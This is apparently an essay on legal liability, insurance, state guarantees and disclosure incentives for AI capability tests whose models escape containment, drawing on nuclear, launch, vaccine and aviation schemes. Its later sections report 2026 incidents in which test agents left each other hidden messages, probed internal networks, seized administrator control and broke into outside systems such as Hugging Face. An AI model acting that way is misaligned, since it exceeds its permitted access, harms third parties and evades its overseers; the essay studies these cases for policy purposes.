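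If the $10 million precaution halves the chance of near misses as well as disasters, the firm now saves $24.5 million a year in punitive damages and $0.5 million from its smaller risk of ruin. The total of $25 million equals what society saves, so the firm takes the precaution.

This depends on the same precaution reducing both risks. A firm could spend $10 million on a fix that prevented only the near misses, and it would save almost as much without making the disaster less likely. Weil therefore wants the largest awards in cases where precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. The Hugging Face breach might be such a case, because a more capable model with the same poor containment could do far more damage. We learn less about the risk of a $50 billion disaster from a model that guessed a weak password on one badly run website.

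The most serious difficulty is estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If the yearly chance of the disaster were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $49 million. If it were 1%, the award would be $4.9 billion, which the firm couldn't pay. Experts could disagree by that much in good faith, and each side would hire experts whose estimates helped its case. Weil's supporters can fairly reply that an insurer or a regulator would need the same estimate, and that awarding no punitive damages treats the uncovered risk as zero, the one figure that is clearly wrong. A court could also start from the low end of the experts' range, which would undercharge for the risk but still be better than charging nothing.

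The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's damages would be lawful. A $490 million award to a hospital that lost $2 million is 245 times its damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

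Weil's side can also cite a precedent, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld a $10 million award to a company with only $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the larger harm would have fallen on the same victim. Punishing a firm that meant no harm for a disaster that might have struck hundreds of other hospitals would go well beyond that ruling. A legislature would probably have a better chance in court if it made firms pay the state a fixed charge for near misses. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply, but the hospital wouldn't receive a windfall of $490 million on top of compensation for its $2 million loss.

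Large awards also give firms a reason to hide near misses. At present, a firm that honestly reports one might face a repair bill and some embarrassment. Under Weil's proposal, it could owe $490 million. If the firm hid half of its near misses, courts would have to award $980 million for each of the others to keep the same incentive, which would give the firm even more reason to hide those too.

Courts could impose smaller awards on firms that report promptly and larger ones on firms caught concealing something, and the law could reward employees who come forward. This would help, but a firm worth $1 billion that already faces a $980 million award could pay little more. Compulsory insurance could do more, because an insurer that had to pay the award would want to read the logs before anything went wrong. California and several other states would first have to lift their bans on insuring punitive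 damages.

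## Taxpayer support: caps, guarantees and compensation funds

If a test escape cost outsiders $2 billion, the $300 million of insurance that OpenAI reportedly has would cover 15% of the loss. Unless the state intervened, the developer would bear the rest if it had the money, and the victims would if it didn't. The American government already shares or limits such losses for nuclear power, rocket launches and vaccines, and those arrangements are the obvious models for public support of AI testing.

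### Four ways for the state to take on a loss

Under a liability cap, the developer or its insurer pays for harm up to a set limit, and the victims bear any losses above it because the law cancels the rest of their claims. Legislators may not think of a cap as a subsidy, since it costs the Treasury nothing unless a later Congress decides to help the victims. The cap also makes the developer less careful, because the developer can ignore any harm above the limit.

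Under a state guarantee, the taxpayer covers losses above the limit of private insurance. If the guarantee has its own upper limit, the developer pays for losses beyond it. Victims do better than under a liability cap, but the developer has little reason to prevent losses that the taxpayer would cover, unless the state charges a fee that falls when the developer takes more care.

The state can also set up a no-fault compensation fund financed by a levy on developers. The industry then pays all compensation until the fund runs out, and passes some of the cost on to its customers. If ten developers contribute equally, each bears only a tenth of the cost of the harm its own tests cause, although each also has a reason to complain if the other nine have poor containment.

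If general taxes finance the fund, taxpayers cover the whole loss, and the developer risks only its reputation and any fines. Legislators also have to decide who qualifies. After the Pirbright outbreak, for example, the British government paid for slaughtered animals but not for the lost sales of farmers whose herds stayed healthy. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and set up a tax-funded scheme, which paid about $7 billion to injured people and bereaved families who agreed not to sue.

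### Nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when people generally believed that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A reactor's owner is liable to the public for an accident and, after a severe release of radiation, must give up most of its legal defences. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor or $15 billion in total. A 5% surcharge brings the full amount, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability.

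For large reactors, Price-Anderson combines a liability cap with an industry fund. Congress has committed only to considering further help, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from, so Trout and colleagues overstate the commitment when they describe the government as covering a third layer. The act does provide a government guarantee for small reactors. The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays claims above the required insurance until the total reaches $560 million.

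The scheme worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, although the last lawsuit ended only in 2003.

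No American accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance, so nobody knows how well the rest would work. The industry's contribution could arrive slowly, because an owner owes at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, collecting $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. The total might also be too small. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

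Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated its value at only about $600,000 per reactor per year, but any such estimate depends on the chance of an accident that the United States has never had.

The shared layer gives reactor owners a reason to watch each other. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry's own inspection body, after its warnings were ignored, once took them to a power company's board, which led to the dismissal of two top executives. A shared fund for AI tests would give its members the same reason to watch each other, as would a mutual insurer.

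But there are only a handful of leading developers, and five of them would have to promise $3 billion each to match what 95 reactors provide. A levy per reactor is also easy to administer because reactors are large and don't move, whereas a developer can repeat a capability test thousands of times at little cost, and a model could escape each time. A levy on developers would therefore have to depend on how much they test and how well they contain their models.

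Nuclear liability law is not much help with harm that crosses borders. Under an international convention, countries contribute to the cost of each other's nuclear accidents, but this would currently add only about $57 million for an accident in the United States. A model can reach a hospital in Australia as easily as one in Ohio, and the Australian hospital might be able to sue in Australia, where an American liability cap might not apply.

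The lack of loss data is a less decisive objection. Trout and colleagues say that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were rating accident risk with remarkable accuracy despite having very few accidents to learn from, and they credit much of this to inspections by specialist engineers. AI insurers could also hire engineers, but they would have less time to learn, because reactors run for decades and developers replace their models within months.

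### Rocket launches

Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a company that wants a licence to launch a rocket must be able to cover the "maximum probable loss" to third parties and government property, usually by buying insurance. Federal officials estimate this loss for each launch. For third parties, it is the largest loss with a probability of at least one in ten million. The company never has to have more than $500 million in insurance or other funds for third-party claims.

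If claims exceed the insurance, the government pays up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or roughly $4 billion today. It pays only if Congress provides the money, according to PolicyRisk's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*. The launch company is liable for anything above that limit. The guarantee doesn't cover the company's wilful misconduct.

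If the officials' estimates are right, taxpayers face a one-in-ten-million chance of paying $4 billion, so the guarantee has an expected cost of $400 per launch. If the real chance were one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $400,000. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has at times criticised the method behind the estimates as outdated.

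A dangerous capability test, like a launch, has a date, a responsible company and a plan that an official could check beforehand. But engineers can calculate where a launch's debris might fall and how many people live there, and nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a model that might copy itself onto other people's machines. Launches are also too expensive to repeat casually, so the guarantee probably doesn't cause many extra ones. A guarantee that made each capability test cheaper could easily lead to a lot more testing, including tests with little value to anyone but the company.

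Rocket launches and AI tests also differ when the victims are abroad. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a rocket owes compensation for damage on the ground in other countries even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The American government would therefore owe foreign victims of a launch some compensation even without its guarantee. It has no such treaty obligation for AI models, so a guarantee covering foreign victims of a test would be an entirely new commitment.

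Congress created the launch guarantee in 1988. Supporters argued that government and industry should share the risk and that American companies faced stiff foreign competition, according to Via Satellite's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004). Congress had extended the guarantee four times by then, and SpaceNews reported another extension in a defence bill in December 2024. AI companies could make the same argument about competition, and a temporary guarantee for them might last as long.

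### Vaccine injuries

Between 1978 and 1981, people filed only nine lawsuits against the makers of a combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Prices rose steeply, and two of the three American makers left the market. The remaining maker estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

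In 1986, Congress created a no-fault programme to stop this. A tax on vaccines funds it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people have to apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They don't have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury if the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time, such as four hours for a severe allergic reaction to a tetanus vaccine. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025).

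Vaccine buyers therefore pay for all of the compensation. The government buys about half of American childhood vaccines, so taxpayers cover part of the tax. Every manufacturer pays the same rate whatever its safety record, so the tax does not reward care. This matters less for vaccines than for AI tests, because American regulators approve each vaccine before anyone can sell it but do not approve the containment of AI tests in advance.

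This history is probably the best argument for giving testers some protection. But vaccine makers earned little from each dose and could easily switch to other medicines, whereas a large AI developer can hardly sell a new model without testing it. No developer is known to have stopped testing because outsiders might sue. The comparison is more convincing for non-profits and universities.

People who get vaccines also benefit from them directly, unlike a clinic that an escaped model has broken into, and doctors can estimate injury rates from hundreds of millions of doses. Haykel thinks the lack of similar data is a critical obstacle to a fund for harm by AI agents, because the administrators wouldn't know what to charge. He suggests a federal incident reporting programme and small pilot schemes. He also warns that the safest developers would stay out of a voluntary fund to avoid subsidising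 the others, so a fund for test escapes should be compulsory.

An official list would work quite well for test escapes. If computer logs showed that a model under test had entered a company's network, the fund could pay for the investigation without anyone having to establish who was careless. The levy is harder to design because tests aren't sold. One option is a small tax on developers' sales. If these came to $200 billion a year, a 0.1% tax would raise $200 million, enough to cover a hundred $2 million repair bills, but covering one $2 billion escape would take ten years of revenue from the tax.

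Funding compensation from general taxes doesn't guarantee that victims get paid. A separate federal programme, which Congress funds directly, covers injuries from vaccines and medicines used in emergencies. It received more than 13,000 claims over Covid vaccines and treatments, and by 2025 it had paid only a few dozen. Claimants face a short deadline and a high standard of proof.

### Trout's proposal

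Trout wants to adapt the nuclear model to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of certain weapons or damage to critical infrastructure. One possible threshold comes from a draft bill by Anthropic on when the government may block a model. It requires an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

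For these events, developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable, and victims could sue only the developer. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance. Trout and colleagues note that the developer can generally recover money from others under such rules, so a careless contractor might still have to pay something.

Trout supports the cap mainly because it makes the risk insurable. An insurer can hold enough money for a known maximum loss but not for an unlimited one. Making only the developer liable also lets insurers offer more cover, because a single accident then can't lead to claims under several companies' policies. Victims should get their money sooner because they wouldn't have to prove fault or work out whom to sue. Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) also takes Price-Anderson as a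 model for compensating victims of AI.

Trout adds that the developers that most underestimate the risks may be the most successful, because caution slows their competitors. An insurance premium would make them pay for those risks in advance.

One objection to a cap is that it rewards carelessness. Trout replies that a firm can't pay more than it has anyway, which is the judgment-proof problem, and that a cap well above the firm's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make it pay more than it does now. This is a good answer for a contractor with $5 million, but a much weaker one for Anthropic, which has more than $130 billion. A $16 billion cap, like the one for nuclear reactors, would excuse Anthropic from damages it could afford to pay, and nobody would sell the insurance for a cap above $130 billion. A cap that rose with the developer's assets would avoid some of these problems,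 though insurers would find it harder to work with.

Trout also thinks that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. That may be a reason to avoid a higher cap for AI development in general, but it is less persuasive for tests, because it would often be right to run a test less if it could cause a loss of that size.

A liability cap can also leave victims uncompensated for losses above it, in which case they are in effect subsidising the developer. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) accept that the nuclear cap helps victims get their money quickly but point out that it doesn't limit the harm itself.

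*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government indemnity for risks that no private insurer will take. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so they might as well charge for it beforehand. This seems right, and it is the best argument for an official guarantee. He criticises the fees the government charged nuclear plants for its indemnity, because they depended only on a plant's maximum output and gave owners no reason to run it more safely.

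The fee Trout proposes would depend on the risk, as estimated by a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, experts would earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say a disaster has a 1% chance, but the group expected only 15% to say so, those who gave that answer would get a bonus. Trout admits the method needs more testing.

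He would charge the fee for each training run, scaled to the computing power used. This might suit the risks of building a model, but it would hardly distinguish a well-contained test from a badly contained one. His research outline, MATS's *Cristian Trout*, mentions an alternative in which the state requires security measures without trying to price the risk. This looks more practical for test escapes, because inspectors can check a network connection more easily than experts can agree on the probability of a disaster.

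A cap would also be hard to pass in Washington now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in September not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In October, the administration's AI task force said that companies must remedy "any and all harm" from incidents involving their models, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Taken literally, that statement rules out a cap.

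### A $2 billion escape under each design

Suppose a model escapes from a carefully run test and shuts down hospitals and cloud companies, which lose $2 billion. The developer has $300 million of liability insurance with no deductible and can afford to pay the rest. The law recognises all of the losses. The terms are as follows:

- **Full strict liability:** the developer owes everything, and the state doesn't help.
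- **Cap:** the developer and its insurer owe no more than $500 million.
- **Guarantee:** the state pays the next $1.5 billion above the insurance, and the developer pays anything beyond that.
- **Industry fund:** ten developers, including this one, equally share whatever the insurance doesn't cover.
- **Tax-funded fund:** the fund replaces lawsuits and pays all losses.

| | Developer | Insurers | Other developers | Taxpayers | Victims |
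|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | $1.7 billion | $300 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Cap | $200 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing | $1.5 billion |
| Guarantee | $200 million | $300 million | nothing | $1.5 billion | nothing |
| Industry fund | $170 million | $300 million | $1.53 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Tax-funded fund | nothing | nothing | nothing | $2 billion | nothing |

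The developer pays $200 million under both the cap and the guarantee. Under the cap, a hospital that lost $40 million gets $10 million if the victims share the money in proportion to their losses. A politician who supports a cap but opposes a bailout is still giving the developer the same $1.5 billion, but at the expense of the hospitals and cloud companies instead of taxpayers.

To see the effect on care, suppose the test had a 0.1% chance of this escape, and a $600,000 precaution would have halved that chance. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $1 million of expected harm. If the insurer adjusts its premium to the risk, the developer buys the precaution only under full strict liability, where it saves the developer $1 million. It saves $250,000 under the cap or the guarantee, $235,000 under the industry fund, and nothing under the tax-funded one.

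Charging the developer a fee equal to the state's expected payout can fix this for the guarantee. The fee is $1.5 million without the precaution and $750,000 with it. The developer then saves the full $1 million and takes the precaution. But if the state's experts think the risk is a tenth of what it really is, the precaution reduces the fee by only $75,000, and the developer skips it.

The guarantee is much more useful when the tester is poor. If the tester had only $100 million and the same insurance, victims would lose $1.6 billion under full strict liability but $100 million under the guarantee. For a rich developer, the guarantee mainly protects its shareholders.

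The state could instead guarantee payment to victims without excusing the developer. Haykel describes how a federal oil spill fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from it. A similar fund for test escapes could pay the hospitals at once and then collect $1.7 billion from a developer that could afford it. Taxpayers would lose money only when the developer couldn't pay. This seems better than any of the four simple designs, although the fund would need good lawyers and a clear legal right to recover the money.

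### Tests that the state orders or runs

Public money is easiest to justify when the state chose to have the test done. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state compensation can leave profits with companies while the public pays for their losses. It finds little scholarly support for schemes funded entirely by the state, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. A test by a government institute clearly fits this exception, as does a company's test if officials ordered it and set the dangerous conditions.

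American law already treats some contractors this way. A provision published by GovInfo lets NASA protect companies that provide its launches against claims above their own insurance. The Department of Energy can go further and cover the entire liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites for an accident, up to $16.6 billion. It can still fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties if they break those rules knowingly and wilfully.

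The Department of Energy's approach would suit tests that the government orders. Victims would get public money, and the contractor would still pay a penalty if it left a connection open against instructions. For non-profit contractors, the department's fines can't exceed the management fee in the contract. A small research group could accept a similar limit, but an unlimited fine might discourage it from taking the work.

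When the state doesn't run or order a test, it is usually better for taxpayers to fund the test than to pay for its accidents. If the public should contribute a share because it benefits from testing, it can do so by paying directly for the protection that tests provide.

In the earlier example, a test is worth $0.4 million to the tester and $0.5 million to the public, but the tester cancels it under strict liability. If the state promises to pay for any escape, the tester goes ahead but has no financial reason to buy the $0.3 million containment. Taxpayers then face a 5% chance of a $20 million escape, which is an expected cost of $1 million for a test worth $0.5 million to them. If the state instead pays slightly more than $0.1 million towards the test and leaves the tester liable, the tester runs the test and buys the containment.

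A payment for a test also has a known cost, and the state can make it conditional on sharing the results with defenders. The main risk is waste, because a developer will accept money for a test it would have run anyway. Officials could reduce that risk by paying mainly for tests by non-profits and universities, or for tests that developers have no commercial reason to run.

Even when the government pays for a test, a guarantee is still needed if an escape could cost far more than the tester owns. If the government orders a test with a 0.1% chance of an escape costing $2 billion, and the contractor has $300 million of insurance, the expected loss above the insurance is $1.7 million. The agency that orders the test should have to take that $1.7 million from its own budget, so that its officials have a reason to be careful.

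## How the payment rule affects testing and disclosure

A lawsuit, an insurance claim and a compensation fund all depend on somebody finding out that a model escaped a test and whose model it was. The tester is usually best placed to find out, and sometimes nobody else will. When Anthropic contacted two of the companies its models had broken into, neither had noticed anything.

The payment rule affects more than containment. Liability can distort a tester's decisions about whether to run a test, record what it learns, search its logs for escapes, and disclose any it finds. A rule that improves one of these decisions may make another worse.

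### When knowledge is expensive

Strict liability can lead a tester to cancel a test that is barely worth running. Negligence can discourage developers from checking for dangers, because courts judge a tester partly by what it knew. A developer that learns its model can get out of a standard container has to buy a better one or risk losing a lawsuit, while one that never checked may be able to argue that nobody expected the problem.

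In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell finds that strict liability gives people the right incentive to investigate a risk, because they keep the whole saving from any harm they prevent. Negligence gives them that incentive only if courts also consider whether a careful person would have investigated.

Suppose a tester can pay $50,000 for a containment inspection that has a 10% chance of finding an open internet connection. Closing the connection would cost $100,000, and leaving it open would create a 5% chance of a $20 million loss, or $1 million in expected harm. Closing it would therefore save $900,000 on average. A 10% chance of that saving is worth $90,000, which is more than the inspection costs, so the tester ought to buy the inspection.

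Under strict liability, the tester buys the inspection. Under a negligence rule based only on what the tester knew, it doesn't, because skipping the inspection costs it nothing, while inspecting costs $60,000 on average, including the occasional repair. If the court also treats a failure to inspect as careless, skipping the inspection costs the tester $100,000 on average, so it buys the inspection.

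American courts ask what a defendant should have known, so ignorance alone is not a defense to negligence. But the victim has to show that a careful tester would have inspected the containment, which is hard when few outsiders know how laboratories contain their models. It is much easier to prove that a laboratory knew about a problem when there is an email in which an engineer complains about an open connection.

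When victims must prove carelessness to be paid, keeping records is risky for the tester. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance of causing a $20 million loss, and victims could prove carelessness in one case in four. The tester would expect to pay $250,000. If its engineers wrote up every near miss, they would learn enough to cut the chance of a loss to 4%, but victims could then prove carelessness in three cases out of four, and the tester would expect to pay $600,000. The records would prevent $200,000 of expected harm but cost the tester an extra $350,000. Under strict liability, keeping them would save the tester $200,000, because victims wouldn't need the records to win.

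OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach contains the kind of evidence a claimant would want. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in a service meant for downloading software, and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the download service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

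A company with worse records would have published a vaguer report and been harder to sue. OpenAI published these facts anyway, which is evidence against the most cynical view of how companies behave, though several state officials were already asking questions. The report also shows that records are of little use if they don't reach the right people. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered.

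Strict liability reduces the disadvantage of knowing about a risk but doesn't remove it. Records can still support punitive damages, show the knowledge that a victim has to prove under the statutes against break-ins, or embarrass the company. Neither strict liability nor negligence guarantees that testers will report an escape, and strict liability makes reporting more expensive for careful ones. A tester with good containment and good logs can report an escape and owe nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it owes the whole loss once the victim learns who is responsible.

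### A $10 million secret

Suppose a test escape costs an outsider $10 million. If the tester reports the escape, it owes the full amount. If it keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that somebody will trace the escape to it and make it pay, so concealment costs it $4 million on average. A tester that cares only about money will therefore keep quiet, because the law makes silence $6 million cheaper on average.

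One fix is to add a penalty for concealment. If the penalty is $15 million, a tester that hides the escape has a 40% chance of paying $25 million, an expected cost of $10 million. That equals the cost of reporting, so any penalty above $15 million makes reporting cheaper. The victim then gets the full $10 million, and the tester still has the right incentive to prevent the escape.

The other fix is to charge the tester less if it reports promptly. It would pay $4 million, and a fund would pay the victim the remaining $6 million. This follows Louis Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which showed that the law can get people to report violations by charging them slightly less than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. Deterrence hardly changes, and the state spends less on investigations.

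| Rule | Cost to tester of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | What the victim gets after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages only | $10 million | $4 million | $10 million, but the tester hides |
| Full damages and a $15 million penalty for hiding | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reduced payment and a fund | $4 million | $4 million | $10 million, of which the fund pays $6 million |

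The fund hardly changes deterrence, which is a drawback if deterrence was already too weak. In this example it was, because a tester with a 40% chance of being caught was already ignoring most of the harm. Suppose $300,000 of containment would cut the chance of the escape from 5% to 1%. It would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, so a tester that bore the full $10 million would buy it. A tester that pays $4 million per escape would save only $160,000, so it wouldn't buy the containment. It would have to bear at least $7.5 million per escape for the savings to cover the price.

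A legislature could combine a concealment penalty with a fund. With a penalty of $8.75 million, hiding an escape costs the tester $7.5 million on average. A tester who reports can then be charged $7.5 million, just enough to make the containment worth buying, and the fund pays the other $2.5 million. Making escapes easier to trace would be cheaper still. If reliable logs and protection for employees who speak up raised the chance of tracing an escape from 40% to 80%, a penalty of $2.5 million would be enough to make testers report without a fund.

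Early notice can also reduce the loss. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it. If a prompt call from the tester would have saved the victim $3 million on its investigation, reporting costs the tester $7 million instead of $10 million, and the necessary penalty falls to $7.5 million.

Penalties don't work on a tester that can't pay them. A contractor with only $5 million loses $5 million if it reports and $2 million on average if it hides, however large the penalty is. Insurance may help. If the contractor's policy has a $1 million deductible and the insurer can refuse to cover a concealed escape, reporting costs $1 million and hiding still costs $2 million on average. Liability policies commonly require prompt notice, but some courts make insurers pay late claims unless the delay harmed the insurer.

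All of this assumes the tester knows about the escape. A penalty that applies only to deliberate concealment gives the tester a reason not to look. A tester that never opens its logs still expects to pay $4 million, while one that opens them and finds an escape faces $10 million. The penalty therefore also has to apply to a tester that failed to make a reasonable search. The fund doesn't have this problem, because the tester expects to pay $4 million whether it looks or not.

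### What other industries have tried

#### Pollution

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. A company that meets all the conditions, including disclosure within 21 days under the policy's 2000 version, avoids the part of the penalty based on how serious the violation was. If the company meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic search, the agency reduces that part by 75%. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and people harmed by the pollution can still sue.

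Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, and also if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported violations and committed themselves to self-policing later improved their compliance. But companies chose whether to report, so part of that improvement may reflect differences between companies that report and those that don't. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that most of the disclosed violations were fairly minor, and many were record-keeping failures.

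This evidence suggests that leniency works best alongside a real chance of being caught. AI testers face no equivalent of pollution inspectors, so copying the discount alone would probably achieve much less. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, so a copy of it would exclude the escapes that matter most to victims.

#### Aviation

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

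The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

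The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will confess to mistakes when the terms are right. The number of lives it has saved is harder to estimate, because air travel became safer for many reasons at once and there is no comparison group. Voluntary reports also do not measure how often an error happens.

Trout and colleagues want a similar anonymous database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. The database would work well for near misses, but reports would be hard to keep anonymous because there are only a handful of leading developers. People in the field could guess who had sent a report about a large swarm of agents in a hacking test. The aviation scheme also deals mainly with events in which nobody was hurt, so it gives little guidance on what a tester owes after a break-in.

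#### Hospitals

From 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals told patients about medical errors and offered compensation when an internal review found the care unreasonable. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state.

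A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) is stronger because it compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that didn't. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any. This suggests that the fear of honesty being ruinous is exaggerated, though it doesn't prove that honesty saves money.

Apology laws have a worse record. Most American states prevent patients from using some expressions of sympathy or apology as evidence against a doctor. Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu (2011) found that these laws led to faster settlements and smaller payments for severe injuries. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019), using data from a malpractice insurer, found that the laws increased lawsuits against doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery and had little effect on lawsuits against surgeons.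 One plausible explanation is that some patients first learn of a doctor's mistake from the apology.

The same could happen after a test escape, especially with victims who hadn't noticed anything. Making the tester's apology inadmissible wouldn't hide the more important fact that its model was responsible. The hospital programmes are a better example because they combine disclosure with an offer to pay. But a hospital knows its patients and will often treat them again, while a tester may never deal with the victim again.

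#### Data breaches

American law protects documents from disclosure if a company prepares them because it expects litigation. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, customers' lawyers asked for the security company Mandiant's report on the breach. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for ordinary business reasons. Lawyers took rulings like this one as a reason to control investigations more tightly.

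Daniel Woods and colleagues' *Lessons Lost* (2023) drew on 69 interviews with experts in cyber incident response. It found that lawyers directing investigations of these incidents often told technical staff not to write formal reports or record how to fix the weaknesses, and restricted who could see any documents that existed. Interviews can't show how often this happens or how many later breaches it causes. But this evidence applies to AI capability tests better than the other evidence does, because a test escape is a cyber incident, and many of the same lawyers and security companies would probably handle it.

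Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would give the tester a financial reason to have one written. The report would help other companies only if insurers could share its findings.

### How long notice took in 2026

The delays in the known cases varied a good deal, and most of the time passed before the tester had noticed anything.

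| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | When the tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic and three companies | from April | 24 July | 27 July, for two of the three |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | by 9 September |
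| Anthropic and false visa applications | May and August | late September | by 9 October |

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of connecting its models to the breach, but this was partly luck. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether it too had been affected, not knowing that its own agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

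Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in two days, so the search can't have been very difficult. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected in a letter to the company that nothing suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. He also complained that it had withheld the logs and had not said whether these were the only incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. Its first review had missed a set of test sessions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

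These cases favour a duty to search for incidents over a tight reporting deadline. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by at most a few weeks, while a monthly review of the logs might have shortened it by six months.

The Medicare case is the clearest failure to report a known escape. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI had found the problem in mid-August, roughly four weeks before the email. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* also gives that date, but elsewhere reports that OpenAI knew in July, which would mean it waited at least 41 days after finding the problem. OpenAI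 has admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The email's wording also made it easy to mistake for a helpful tip from a researcher. It reported "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" and recommended that the agency investigate. The agency checked the mailbox only once a day, and took another five days to tell Australia's cyber security centre. A useful notice would state plainly that the sender's model broke into the victim's system, when it did so and what it accessed or changed, because the victim needs those facts to repair the damage and make a claim.

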